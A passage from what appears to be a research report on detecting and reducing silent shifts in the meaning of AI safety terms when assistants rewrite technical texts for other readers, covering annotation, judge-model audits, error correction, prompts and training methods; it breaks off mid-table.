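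Lucy and colleagues checked the method against 11,548 pairs of a word and a subfield, where the online dictionary Wiktionary marks the word as specialised to that subfield. At the same cutoff, scores for senses recovered more of these pairs than scores for whole words. But the researchers didn't measure how many of the method's other finds were mistakes, because Wiktionary doesn't list every specialised sense.

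The program will probably make quite a few mistakes. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) reports tests of several methods on text with a natural mix of words, many of which have only one sense. No unsupervised method beat the simple rule of putting all uses of a word into one cluster. This result is less damaging for a search that starts with words suspected of having several senses, because the simple rule could never find a difference in those. Still, the program's output is only a list of candidates, and someone should read a couple of dozen uses from each community before accepting a term.

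The method can also miss important terms. It counts a cluster as a sense only if the second most common substitute appears at least 10 times in the sample, so it will usually miss a sense that accounts for less than 1% of a word's uses. "Alignment" in the sense of preventing an AI takeover could easily be that rare in the abstracts Lucy and colleagues studied, which date from 2000 to 2019. They also analysed only single words, which excludes terms like "distribution shift", and their collection contained no legislation. A search for differences between researchers and regulators would need recent papers and a second collection of laws, guidance and standards.

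A single community may also use a term inconsistently. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) describes a "Semantic Uniformity Score", which measures how similar the contexts are in which one field uses a term. Astrophysics was more uniform than sociology. A low score for "alignment" within machine learning would give the team a reason not to assign a single sense to the whole source community, though differences in topic or genre can also lower the score.

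### Sampling passages and labelling senses

The team should choose passages at random from real documents, because hand-picked passages tend to be the ones that show a difference most clearly. It should also take a few uses of a term from each of many documents, rather than many uses from a few documents.

Two kinds of control passage are useful: those in which both communities use the term in the same sense, and those in which the senses differ but the difference would change nothing for the named reader. Any flag on either kind is a false positive.

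At least three members of the source community should read each passage, along with any definition in the document, and label the sense in which the passage uses the term. At least three members of the reader community should see only the sentence containing the term, because a summary may include little else from the passage, and label the sense they would assume. Neither group should see the other's answers. Both groups should be able to answer "the text doesn't settle it".

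*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) shows that such labelling can be hard even for professionals. Three lexicographers reviewed difficult cases from a standard test of general English, using the fine sense distinctions of the dictionary database WordNet. Their agreement was 0.537 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The review led to 211 changed labels and the removal of 56 items that had no answer. Merging fine senses into coarser ones raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy with each of the four coarser lists used.

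If expert labellers can't agree on what "safety" means in a passage, no one can say whether a rewrite changed its sense. A team should therefore merge two senses that its labellers keep confusing, unless the difference would affect what a reader does. It should also publish the labellers' level of agreement for each term.

Models could do some of this work. Given WordNet's list of senses, the best model in the same study chose the right one 95.6% of the time. This figure is for general English and depends on having the list, but it suggests that a model could label the source passages if people checked a sample. Having a model label the reader's side would be riskier, because the team would then be measuring the model's prediction of what regulators assume, which may be wrong in the same way as the rewrites.

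### Requesting and scoring the rewrites

The request should name a reader and the decision that reader must make. "Summarise this for an official who must decide whether the system may go on sale" gives the assistant more context than "summarise this for a regulator", and it lets scorers judge which differences matter. The team should record the exact prompt, the model version and whether the input included a definition of the term. It can also request a second rewrite of each passage for a reader in the source community. That reader already understands the term as the source uses it, so any flag is a false positive.

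The table applies the four scores to the paper on the robust classifier, rewritten for a regulator.

| Score | Example from a rewrite | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | "After an attacker made tiny changes to the pictures, the system still labelled 70% correctly." | The claim is the same, although the word "robust" has gone |
| Changed with a flag | "The system is robust. (Here this refers to tiny, deliberate pixel changes, and not to bad weather or new cameras.)" | The regulator would have assumed another sense, but the note corrects it |
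| Changed silently | "The system is robust." | The regulator will assume another sense |
| Dropped | The summary doesn't mention robustness | The regulator learns nothing about it, true or false |

If an assistant flags a change in a term's meaning but gives the wrong meaning, the change should still count as silent, because the reader is still misled and may now be more confident.

The rate of silent sense change excludes occurrences that the rewrites drop. If the sources contain 500 divergent occurrences and the rewrites drop 100, the rate is the share of the remaining 400 that the assistant changed silently. If the dropped occurrences were included, an assistant could improve its rate by leaving out every difficult term. Reporting the 20% that it dropped next to the rate makes these omissions visible.

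The false-flag rate is the share of controls that received a flag. A report should always give it alongside the silent-change rate, because an assistant could avoid all silent changes by flagging every term and would avoid all false flags by flagging none.

### Asking readers a question that depends on the sense

Scorers have to predict how a regulator will understand a sentence. A more direct method is to give real regulators the assistant's rewrite and ask them a question whose answer depends on how they read the safety term. This costs more, but it measures whether the rewrite misleads them.

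The closest precedent is *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023), a study in which 112 native English speakers answered 180 multiple-choice questions about 60 passages. Each person read six passages in one version: the original, a human simplification or the output of one of nine automatic systems. Every question had four possible answers and an "unanswerable" option for when the passage didn't support the question or its answers.

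Readers of the originals answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.1% for the best automatic system, 74.4% for ChatGPT and 20.5% for the worst system. People got more than a fifth of the questions wrong even with the unchanged text, so a test of rewrites has to subtract this baseline. The ranking of the systems stabilized only after about 40 passages, or 120 questions, which suggests how large a test should be.

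For the robust classifier, one could ask regulators what the researchers had tested:

- pictures with tiny, deliberate changes
- pictures taken in bad weather or with new cameras
- both
- the text doesn't say

The researchers tested only the first. The second and third answers show that the rewrite misled the reader, while the fourth shows only that it left something out.

Suppose that 35% of regulators who read the assistant's summary choose one of the two misleading answers. A second group, assigned at random, reads a careful rewrite by someone who knows both fields, and 5% of them choose a misleading answer. The assistant's wording then accounts for about 30 percentage points of misunderstanding. Without the second group, we couldn't tell how many regulators would have misread even a good summary.

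Questions can also be too easy. For *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), four readers answered two comprehension questions on each of 20 paragraphs, each of which had two versions. They answered every question correctly for both versions, so the questions couldn't have detected a difference. Researchers can screen out such questions with a small pilot in which some people get the bare sentence with the source's definition and others get the same sentence with the reader community's definition. They then keep only the questions that the two groups answer differently.

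A model can write and answer the questions too. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for literary translation. One prompt has a model write questions about the source, another has a model answer them from the translation, and a program compares the answers with those from the source or a reference translation. When a reference translation was available, letting the model see the competing translations before it wrote its questions raised GPT-4o's agreement with experts on which translation was better from 59.4% to 65.0%, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 63.3% to 58.3%.

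For safety terms, the main difficulty is that the model answering the questions may have learned in training that papers on image classifiers use "robust" to mean resistance to attacks. It could then answer correctly from a summary that would mislead a regulator. Automatic questions are better suited to finding dropped claims.

### An audit of judge models

Expert scoring is slow, so a large test will probably use a judge model to decide whether each rewrite kept the source's meaning. In November 2026, Kaliutau tested how well such judges detect one known change. The edits altered certainty and scope, not the senses of terms, but the results are relevant to any test that uses a judge model.

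Kaliutau took 80 short passages and planted one change in each. Forty edits altered a modal verb, such as "may" to "will". Another 29 altered a frequency or quantity, such as "some" to "all", and 11 altered precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four judges then saw each change under three conditions:

- In the bare condition, the planted edit was the only difference from the original.
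- In the rewrite condition, the model Gemma 4 31B had also reworded the rest of the passage but copied the edited sentence exactly.
- In the checklist condition, the judges saw the same rewrites with an extra instruction.

The extra instruction was to compare the texts claim by claim, checking qualifications, negations, causal wording, how widely and how often each claim was said to hold, and whether it was presented as possible or necessary. It was also to reject any text that added or dropped anything, or stated a claim with different certainty, even if the gist matched.

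Each prompt also contained two controls. One differed from the original only by a heading, so the judge should have approved it, and the other denied what the original claimed. The table shows how often the judges wrongly approved the planted change. The last two columns, in percentage points, compare only passages for which a judge gave a usable answer under both conditions.

| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist | Increase from rewriting | Reduction from checklist |
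|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

All four judges were more lenient when the surrounding prose was also rewritten. Among the complete pairs, no judge approved an edit on its own but rejected the same edit inside a rewrite.

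In some cases a judge noticed the change and still approved the rewrite. One passage was about how people often think they understand a thing merely because it is familiar. DeepSeek rejected the bare edit, which only changed "often" to "always", but approved the full rewrite on the grounds that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" didn't alter the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite because of the change in frequency. So at least part of the problem was the standard the judge applied, which an instruction can change.

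The evidence for the direction of these effects is strong. Of the 960 planned judgments, 36 were missing, but every effect kept its direction even when each missing judgment was assumed to be the least favourable answer. The judges rejected every denial and approved 909 of the 924 passages with an added heading. But only three of the eight comparisons met the standards for completeness and control results that Kaliutau had set in advance.

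The exact sizes of the reductions are less certain. A review of 24 rewrites found that 20 might contain a change in meaning besides the planted one. A judge could have rejected a rewrite for one of these other changes, so the reductions may overstate how well the checklist helps judges notice a single edit. Gemma also wrote all the rewrites, so it may have been a lenient judge partly because it was judging its own prose.

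The audit doesn't show how many good rewrites the checklist would make judges reject, because the only acceptable texts were originals with a new heading, and an honest paraphrase for a regulator changes far more than that. Even with these texts, the checklist may have caused some wrong rejections, since GLM approved 74 of 78 with the basic prompt and 69 of 77 with the checklist. Kaliutau also used a single annotator, passages from language models, one family of prompts and one response per case, and describes the set as a targeted challenge that can't provide real-world rates.

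Silent sense changes are probably harder to catch than edits that change the wording. A judge can compare "often" with "always", but "robust" with no qualifier may appear in both the source and the rewrite. A checklist for sense changes would need to have the judge identify which sense the source uses, which sense the named reader would assume from the rewrite, and whether the rewrite says which is meant. The judge should also have the relevant entries from the sense inventory. Nobody has tested this checklist, so a team that uses it should first measure the judge's accuracy against human labels.

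### Testing a judge in both directions

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties of a judge. Invariance is the share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict, and sensitivity to meaning is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes its verdict. The paper measures both because a judge could avoid rejecting good rewrites by approving everything, or avoid missing bad ones by rejecting everything.

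In one test, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1% of the meaningful edits. All seven responded more often to edits that widened a claim than to edits that made it more certain, with averages of 38.3% and 26.2%. For example, they responded to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge.

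A judge may thus seem reliable in routine checks and still miss most of the changes it is meant to detect. Most of these judges were small, cheap models, and a larger one might do better. Some may also have detected a change but classed it as too small to affect the score.

Chen and colleagues had three people decide whether each edit changed the meaning, without knowing which sentence had been edited. This check was necessary because the model that generated the supposedly harmless edits sometimes added phrases like "as is well known", which make claims that are not in the evidence. In one batch of 46 such edits, the annotators found that about two-thirds changed the claim. Control passages for safety terms need the same human check, because otherwise a judge that correctly detects a change in meaning will be marked wrong.

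Belem and colleagues gave their judge the same instructions and worked examples as their human annotators, which makes disagreements between the judge and the annotators easier to interpret.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Once the team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the rate. Let θ be the true rate of silent sense change and p the share that the judge marks as silent changes. The judge's sensitivity, q<sub>1</sub>, is the share of real silent changes that it marks. Its specificity, q<sub>0</sub>, is the share of other occurrences that it correctly leaves unmarked. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the judge's marks come from two sources, real changes that it catches and false alarms:

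p = q<sub>1</sub>θ + (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>0</sub> from a calibration set, which is a collection of occurrences that both people and the judge have scored.

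Consider an invented test with 100 documents, each with four divergent occurrences that survived in the rewrite. The judge marks 92 of the 400 as silent changes, or 23%. Its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity 0.95, so

θ = (0.23 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.65 ≈ 0.28.

The count confirms this. If about 111 of the 400 are real silent changes, the judge correctly marks 78 of them and wrongly marks 14 of the other 289, for a total of 92 marked.

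The judge undercounted silent changes here, but it can also overcount them. It would mark 5% of occurrences as silent changes even if an assistant never made any. With these error rates, the uncorrected figure is too high when the true rate is below about 14% and too low when it is above. Comparing two assistants without the correction would therefore understate the difference between their rates.

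### How certain the corrected rate is

Four occurrences in one document provide less evidence than four in different documents, because an assistant that misreads "robust" on page 1 is likely to misread it on page 3 as well. If each document has m occurrences and the correlation between them is ρ (rho), the effective sample size is the total number of occurrences divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four occurrences per document and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1.9, so 400 occurrences provide about as much evidence as 210 independent ones.

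The 95% margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 210) / 0.65 ≈ 0.087,

which gives an interval from about 19% to 36%. Treating all 400 as independent would give a narrower interval, from 21% to 34%, that overstates the evidence. Spreading the sample helps more than enlarging it within the same documents. Two occurrences from each of 200 documents would be worth about 308 independent ones, for the same number of judgments.

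Nobody knows the correlation in advance, but a team can avoid assuming one by resampling whole documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports using this method in a study where GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers drew 82 papers at random from their 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the corrected rate. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In each draw, they also varied GPT-5.4's sensitivity and specificity, because these were estimates too.

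The interval from 19% to 36% doesn't include the uncertainty in the figures of 0.70 and 0.95. Suppose 0.70 was estimated from 100 real silent changes and 0.95 from 100 other occurrences. The basic version of Lee and colleagues' variance formula then widens the interval to between 17% and 38%. Judging more rewrites would narrow it, but even with an unlimited number, the small calibration set would leave a margin of about 6 percentage points either way.

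A judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 makes sense mainly when the team can use one calibration set for many tests. Otherwise, experts could score 200 occurrences directly, each from a different document, and get the same margin of about 6 points without a judge or a correction. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to give a more precise result than direct scoring with the same human effort. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

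*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that such reuse assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates whichever model wrote the text. Kaliutau's results give good reason to doubt this. If judges are more lenient when more of the prose is new, an assistant that rewrites freely will seem to make fewer silent changes than one that stays close to the source. The safest course is to calibrate the judge separately for each assistant. If that takes too much work, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately by features such as length, and the team can do the same for light and heavy rewrites.

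The correction also can't make up for a poor judge. When sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the denominator is close to zero, which greatly magnifies small errors. In Kaliutau's rewrite condition without the checklist, DeepSeek caught 17 of 77 planted edits, a sensitivity of 0.22. If a judge caught silent sense changes at that rate and had a specificity of 0.95, the margin in the invented example would grow from 9 percentage points to about 23. The estimate can also be negative if the judge marks fewer occurrences than its false alarms alone should produce. Lee and colleagues set such results to zero.

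The same method works for all four scores, with a table of error rates in place of sensitivity and specificity. For each true score, the table gives the probability that the judge will assign each of the four. In a six-category simulation by Lee and colleagues, a biased judge counted 127 items in a category that held 150, and the corrected estimate was almost exactly 150. But the calibration set must contain enough examples of every category, and flags may be rare. If only five of the 200 calibration occurrences have a flag, the team can't estimate how often the judge mistakes a flagged change for a silent one, and should have people check every flagged rewrite instead.

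## Reducing silent changes without retraining

Anyone who uses an existing model can reduce silent changes in a term's meaning by changing what they give the model and what they ask for. The measures range from one line in a prompt to a program with several stages. The evidence for them comes from related tasks, such as translating papers and summarising film reviews.

### Keeping the source term beside its rendering

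When an assistant replaces "robust" with a plain description, it can keep the original term in brackets so that the reader can trace the claim: "The system labelled 70% of pictures correctly after an attack (the paper's 'robust accuracy')." This adds a few words, but it also lets a reader who knows the field notice if the description doesn't fit the term.

In *Science Across Languages*, Kleidermacher and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o translate scientific articles into 28 languages. To check the translations, they had the model write 50 multiple-choice questions about each of six articles and then answer them from the translated text. It scored 95.9% on average, compared with 97.3% when it used the English originals.

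Fifteen researchers then read the model's translation of one of their own papers into their native language. Fourteen found few or no problems with how it conveyed the original information. But 13 found the text unnatural or were unhappy with its technical vocabulary, and five said that it "overtranslated", replacing English terms that specialists in their country normally use. For example, the model translated the "gap" between energy levels into Spanish as "brecha" (breach), where many Spanish-speaking physicists would write "gap".

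In a follow-up, Kleidermacher and Zou gave GPT-4o a worked example in which an author had chosen the terms to leave in English. Five of the authors who had complained about terminology compared the new version of an excerpt with a full translation. Three preferred the one with English terms and two the full translation. One author suggested printing the translated word with the English one in brackets, but Kleidermacher and Zou didn't test this.

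As with translation between languages, specialists in each field have settled terms, and a quiz about a paper's findings can miss problems with them. These problems are harder to notice between fields, because a bad translation into another language often looks odd, as "brecha" did to the physicist, while "robust" looks normal to a regulator. Adding the original term in brackets also helps less. A Spanish physicist knows what the English "gap" means, but a regulator who sees "robust" in brackets learns only where the claim came from, so the term needs an explanation too. The study can't show how well such explanations work, because authors reading their own papers already know what every term means.

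Two of the 15 researchers noticed that the model had translated the same term in different ways. Kleidermacher and Zou suggest replacing all the variants with the most common one. That would be risky when translating between fields, because a paper may use "robust" on one page to mean resistant to attacks and on another to mean resistant to bad weather. Translating both the same way would merge two senses that the paper keeps separate.

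### Supplying definitions

The next step is to give the model the source's own definitions. These can remove most errors, as the tests on made-up vocabularies showed, but definitions that the model writes from memory may not help at all. A user should therefore copy the sentence in which the paper defines its term or, if there isn't one, the formula or the description of the test.

Official glossaries are easier to find, but they serve a different purpose. The US standards institute NIST published a guide to its glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023). It explains that the glossary aims to make people aware of a term's several meanings, not to declare one correct. The glossary has room for five definitions per term, and 218 of its 511 terms have at least two.

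One version of NIST's glossary defines "active learning" both as a method in which an algorithm chooses its own training data and as a teaching method in which pupils discuss things in class. But it gives only one definition of "alignment", which is about making powerful AI follow human values. A model that relied on this entry would misinterpret a paper that uses "alignment" to mean following a customer's instructions. In July 2026, NIST's *Glossary* page still offered the list as a beta spreadsheet, with a final release to come.

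The ISO/IEC international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) has more formal weight. The European standards bodies adopted it without changes, and the national bodies of 34 countries must implement it. Engineers who work to European standards may well assume that terms are used as it defines them.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* lists European and American definitions in separate columns, followed by an agreed definition. Its experts didn't aim for complete harmonisation, and they left out terms that legislators were still defining.

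The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's entry for "adversarial machine learning" shows how an agreed definition can hide a difference. In the European column, the term meant an input designed to make a model fail, while in the American column it meant the practice of building systems that resist attacks and studying the attackers. The agreed definition combined the two. In the second edition, the Council kept only the field of study under this term and described the deceptive inputs under "evasion". A reader who saw only the second edition wouldn't know that one side had used "adversarial machine learning" to mean the inputs.

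The second edition also defines "bias" as a system's "differential treatment of different groups", with separate entries for "harmful bias" and "discrimination". The distinction is useful, but the entries leave out the statistical sense, in which a program can be biased even if it treats all groups alike.

| Source of the definition | What it can tell the user | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The source document | What the writer meant | The definition may depend on other parts of the document |
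| NIST's glossary | Which other senses exist | More than half of the terms have only one definition |
| The ISO/IEC standard | What people who work to standards may assume | Many other writers don't follow it |
| The EU–US list | What officials may assume | An agreed definition can leave out a technical sense |

A user can take the writer's meaning from the source and use an official glossary to predict what the reader will assume. If a document states that it follows the ISO/IEC standard, the standard's definition is also the document's own. Otherwise, a model given only the official definition may apply it to a paper that uses the word differently, which is the error the user wants to prevent.

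### One taxonomy or several senses

Shared definitions would remove the need to compare glossaries. In Defense One (2023), Elham Tabassi of NIST says it is difficult but "really important" for people working on AI in fields like healthcare, vehicles and finance to share an understanding of terms such as bias. She prioritizes agreeing on terms over developing ways to measure AI systems.

Gekker and colleagues make the fullest case for a standard taxonomy. They note, for example, that "control" can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or particular guardrails for artificial general intelligence. They argue that without a common language, researchers, funders and policymakers may work separately and miss chances to cooperate. Convening these groups would cost fairly little, and the experts they consulted ranked the idea ninth for cost-effectiveness.

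The main objection to a single definition is that it can hide a dispute. Suppose a standard defined alignment as "doing what the developer intends". Researchers who worry about an AI takeover would still have that worry, but would lose their usual word for it. A policymaker who read that a system was "aligned according to the standard" might think the worry had been resolved.

A glossary can avoid this by listing each term's meanings by community. The lexicon from CDAO, the US military's digital and AI office, similarly defines "agent" separately for AI in general, reinforcement learning and large language models. A glossary can also serve just one sector, as the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026) does for clinical, technical and compliance staff.

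Gekker and colleagues largely accept the objection. Their proposed glossary could include several definitions of a term and explain the context of each. They also recommend recording real disagreements, avoiding "premature standardization", and testing whether new definitions help people understand. Their "standard taxonomy" is therefore less rigid than its name suggests. But even a good glossary only lists the possible senses of a term, and someone still has to work out which one a document uses.

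### Separating disagreement from writing

A model that summarises several sources has to decide what they jointly support and write readable prose. When it does both at once, it can easily lose a disagreement between the sources. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separated the two tasks and tested the method on film reviews.

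1. **Extract the opinions.** A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each review and records whether the critic liked each of seven aspects of the film, such as the plot and the performances.
2. **Combine them.** A formula finds the overall verdict that disagrees least with the reviews taken together.
3. **Put the verdict into words.** A language model turns each combined opinion into a short statement, such as "critics were divided on the pacing".
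4. **Write the summary.** The model joins the statements into a paragraph. It no longer has to decide which critics to include.

For the second step, let ω (omega) be a possible verdict on all seven aspects and K<sub>i</sub> the opinions in review i. The distance d(ω, K<sub>i</sub>) measures how much they disagree. The program chooses the verdict with the lowest total,

D(ω) = f(d(ω, K<sub>1</sub>), …, d(ω, K<sub>n</sub>)),

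where f is a rule for combining the distances. If several verdicts tie, the program averages them.

The choice of f can change the result. In an invented example, six critics like a film's plot (+1) and four dislike it (−1), and the program can also choose "mixed" (0). If f adds the distances, "good" scores 8, "mixed" 10 and "bad" 12. The program chooses "good" because it has the lowest score, and the result doesn't reflect the four critics who disliked the plot. If f takes the largest single distance instead, "good" and "bad" both score 2 and "mixed" scores 1, so the program chooses "mixed". Aghaebe and colleagues want a compromise rather than a majority vote, so anyone who borrows their method should check that the chosen rule produces one.

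The paper compares the method with Fusion-of-N, in which a model receives all the reviews and combines them as it writes. A judge model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries from 1 to 10. The table shows its scores for how well they preserved disagreements between critics.

| Model that wrote the summary | Fusion-of-N | Combining opinions first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
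| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The method greatly improved the two Llama models' scores, made little difference to the Qwen models' scores and lowered GPT-5's. The Llama models' gains overstate the benefit of separating the tasks, because the much larger Qwen2.5-72B processed the reviews for them. Some of the Llama summaries made with Fusion-of-N were also incomplete or unusable, so those models had problems besides leaving out disagreements. Aghaebe and colleagues saw similar patterns when they inspected the summaries of 50 films themselves, but they had picked films for which the scores differed clearly. These results give someone using a strong model little reason to add the formula.

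Two sources can also seem to disagree when they are using a safety term in different senses. If some papers find that a change improved "alignment", meaning task reliability, and others warn that it harmed "alignment", meaning takeover avoidance, summarizing them together as "mixed effects on alignment" would hide both claims.

A user can instead keep the extraction step and skip the formula. The model first lists each claim, what its key term means, who makes the claim and what evidence they give. The user corrects the list, and the model then writes from it. Nobody has tested this version, but it lets the user look for mistakes in a short list before the model turns them into fluent prose.

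### A review that made rival theories complementary

Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, describe what can happen without such a list. They had Claude write two short reviews of research on how food systems become more sustainable, each using 31 papers from a pool of 280. Claude chose the papers for one review and the researchers chose them for the other. Only six papers were in both.

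The review of Claude's selection centered on the field's mainstream theory, in which innovations grow in protected niches and then change the wider system. It presented other theories as variations on it or complements to it. The review of the researchers' selection showed that the theories contradicted each other. It also drew on existing research about power and colonial history, which the first review had listed as future work.

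The second review criticised the mainstream theory without explaining it and left out 11 of the 31 papers. One of the researchers spent eight hours finding and filling the gaps.

When Lahlou and colleagues asked Claude to compare its second review with their edited version, it described the weaknesses well, including that it had mentioned theories without contrasting them. They then asked it to make the improvements it had suggested. It wrote 8,847 words, more than twice the intended length, and suggested that real change might require land occupations and food riots. Later versions added subjects that the papers hardly covered, such as gender. The researchers finally had to ask for a more moderate version.

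This is a first-hand account of one topic, and the researchers judged versions they had helped to write. The two reviews also used different papers, so the comparison can't show whether Claude hid a dispute or whether the papers it chose treated the theories as complementary. It does show that the choice of sources can determine whether a disagreement appears, and that asking a model to be more critical can make it exaggerate. A user should therefore choose sources from each side and ask the model to cite a passage for every disagreement it reports. Checking that the summary includes every source would have revealed the 11 missing papers.

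### A tool for interdisciplinary meetings

Some developers have built these steps into software. *Aïra* (Mirji, Degbotse and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that turns the transcript of a research meeting into a plan for working together. The assistant uses four agents, each of which is OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions.

The first agent identifies the disciplines, goals and resources mentioned in the meeting. The other three then work in parallel. One describes how each discipline sees the problem and suggests disciplines that are missing. Another records decisions, assumptions and disagreements, including what the group gained or lost by each choice. The last writes a glossary of terms that are likely to cause confusion between the disciplines. (The agent that suggests missing disciplines also gets help from a small model that the developers trained for this purpose, but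 the glossary and the record of disagreements rely on prompts alone.)

Mirji and colleagues tried aïra with 17 participants in a summer programme for philosophers and neuroscientists. The participants filled in surveys before and after using it, and described its plans as helpful for "clarifying unfamiliar terminology", among other things. The pilot was meant to show that the tool could work in practice, not to measure how well it works. It had no comparison group, and Mirji and colleagues do not report checking whether the glossaries were correct.

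The comment about unfamiliar terminology also points to a limit, because people know when they need help with an unfamiliar word, but silent sense changes usually involve familiar ones. A better test would use meetings in which two disciplines use the same word differently, and count how often the glossary lists both senses. Aïra has an advantage over an assistant that only reads documents because the people who used the word are present and can correct its glossary.

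### A prompt to try

The following prompt combines the measures that need no extra software. The user fills in the square brackets.

> Rewrite the passage below for [reader], who must decide [decision].
>
> Check each use of these terms: [terms]. Work out what each one means from the source's own definitions and measurements. Then compare that with what this reader would assume, using the list of senses below. If the source doesn't settle the meaning, tell the reader so.
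>
> If the difference could affect the decision, state the claim in plain words and keep the source's term beside it. Add one short note on what the term means here and what it doesn't mean. If the difference doesn't matter to this reader, add no note.
>
> If the source contains a disagreement, report who holds each view. Don't invent disagreements or present rival views as parts of one approach.
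>
> State each claim with the same certainty as the source.
>
> Source's definitions: [text]
> Senses by community: [text]
> Passage: [text]

The prompt includes the last instruction because a similar one made changes in certainty less common, though it came nowhere near eliminating them. Nobody has tested the whole prompt. A user can have a second model check the result with the kind of checklist that made judge models stricter.

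Suppose a hospital manager must decide whether to publish a program's predicted waiting times, and the developers write in their report, "We accepted a bias of −2 minutes in exchange for lower variance." Elsewhere in the report, they define bias as the average of the predicted wait minus the actual wait.

An assistant asked only for a simple summary might write:

> The system is slightly biased, but its developers consider this acceptable.

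The manager could easily conclude that the program treats some patients unfairly and that the developers don't mind. With the prompt and the definition, a good answer would be:

> On average, the program predicts waits that are two minutes too short. The report calls this "bias", meaning average error, not unfair treatment. The developers accepted this error because it made the predictions less dependent on which past records the program learned from. The passage gives no separate results for different groups of patients.

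The user should also run the prompt with a statistician as the reader, to check that it adds no false flags.

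## Training models to flag differences in meaning

A search found no research papers on training a model to notice when a term will mean something different to new readers and to tell them so. The methods below come from work on ambiguous requests, and nobody has shown that they work for this task. Training is still worth considering, because a prompt helps only people who already suspect that a word has two senses.

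Rewriting a text differs from answering an ambiguous question, where the user may have meant any of the possible readings. The source text usually makes clear which sense of a term it uses, and problems arise when readers assume a different one. An assistant that lists both senses must therefore also say which one the source uses.

### Listing the interpretations

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to answer an ambiguous request with a short list of interpretations, each with its own answer. In one example, a user asks a film database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the two readings need different queries. The model writes both queries and labels each with its reading, so the user can choose without another exchange.

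The training data gave the correct answers to each request but no interpretations. Training then worked in four steps.

1. The model reasons about what the user might mean and writes up to five interpretations, each with an answer.
2. A program matches the model's answers one to one with the correct answers, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. Two database queries have a similarity of 1 if they return the same results and 0 otherwise. For answers in ordinary language, similarity depends on shared words.
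3. The program computes a reward from the matches.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm compares 16 responses to the same request and makes the better ones more likely.

Let S be the total similarity of the matched pairs, |A| the number of correct answers and |P| the number of answers the model gave. The reward for an ambiguous request is recall,

R = S / |A|,

and the reward for a clear request is precision,

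R = S / |P|.

The model scores 1/2 if it finds only one of the two film queries and 1 if it finds both. For a clear request, giving the correct query and an invented alternative scores 1/2, so the model does better to give the correct query alone. Repeating an answer in other words doesn't raise the score, because each correct answer can match only once.

However, the model loses reward for inventing an interpretation only when the request is clear. If it lists both correct film queries and a third that makes no sense, it still earns a recall reward of 2/2.

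Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, separately on two collections. Abg-CoQA has questions asked during conversations about a passage, and 741 of its 6,468 training questions are ambiguous. Ambrosia has database requests, of which 1,026 out of 3,406 are ambiguous. They repeated the ambiguous examples until these outnumbered the clear ones three to one. They also tested the model trained on Ambrosia on AmbiQT, a separate collection of 1,954 database requests.

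They compared the method with prompting, which gives the model the same instructions without training it, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct responses. In the table, coverage is the percentage of ambiguous requests for which the model found every correct answer. Precision is the percentage of its answers to clear requests that were correct.

| Method | Abg-CoQA coverage | Abg-CoQA precision | Ambrosia coverage | Ambrosia precision | AmbiQT coverage |
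|---|---|---|---|---|---|
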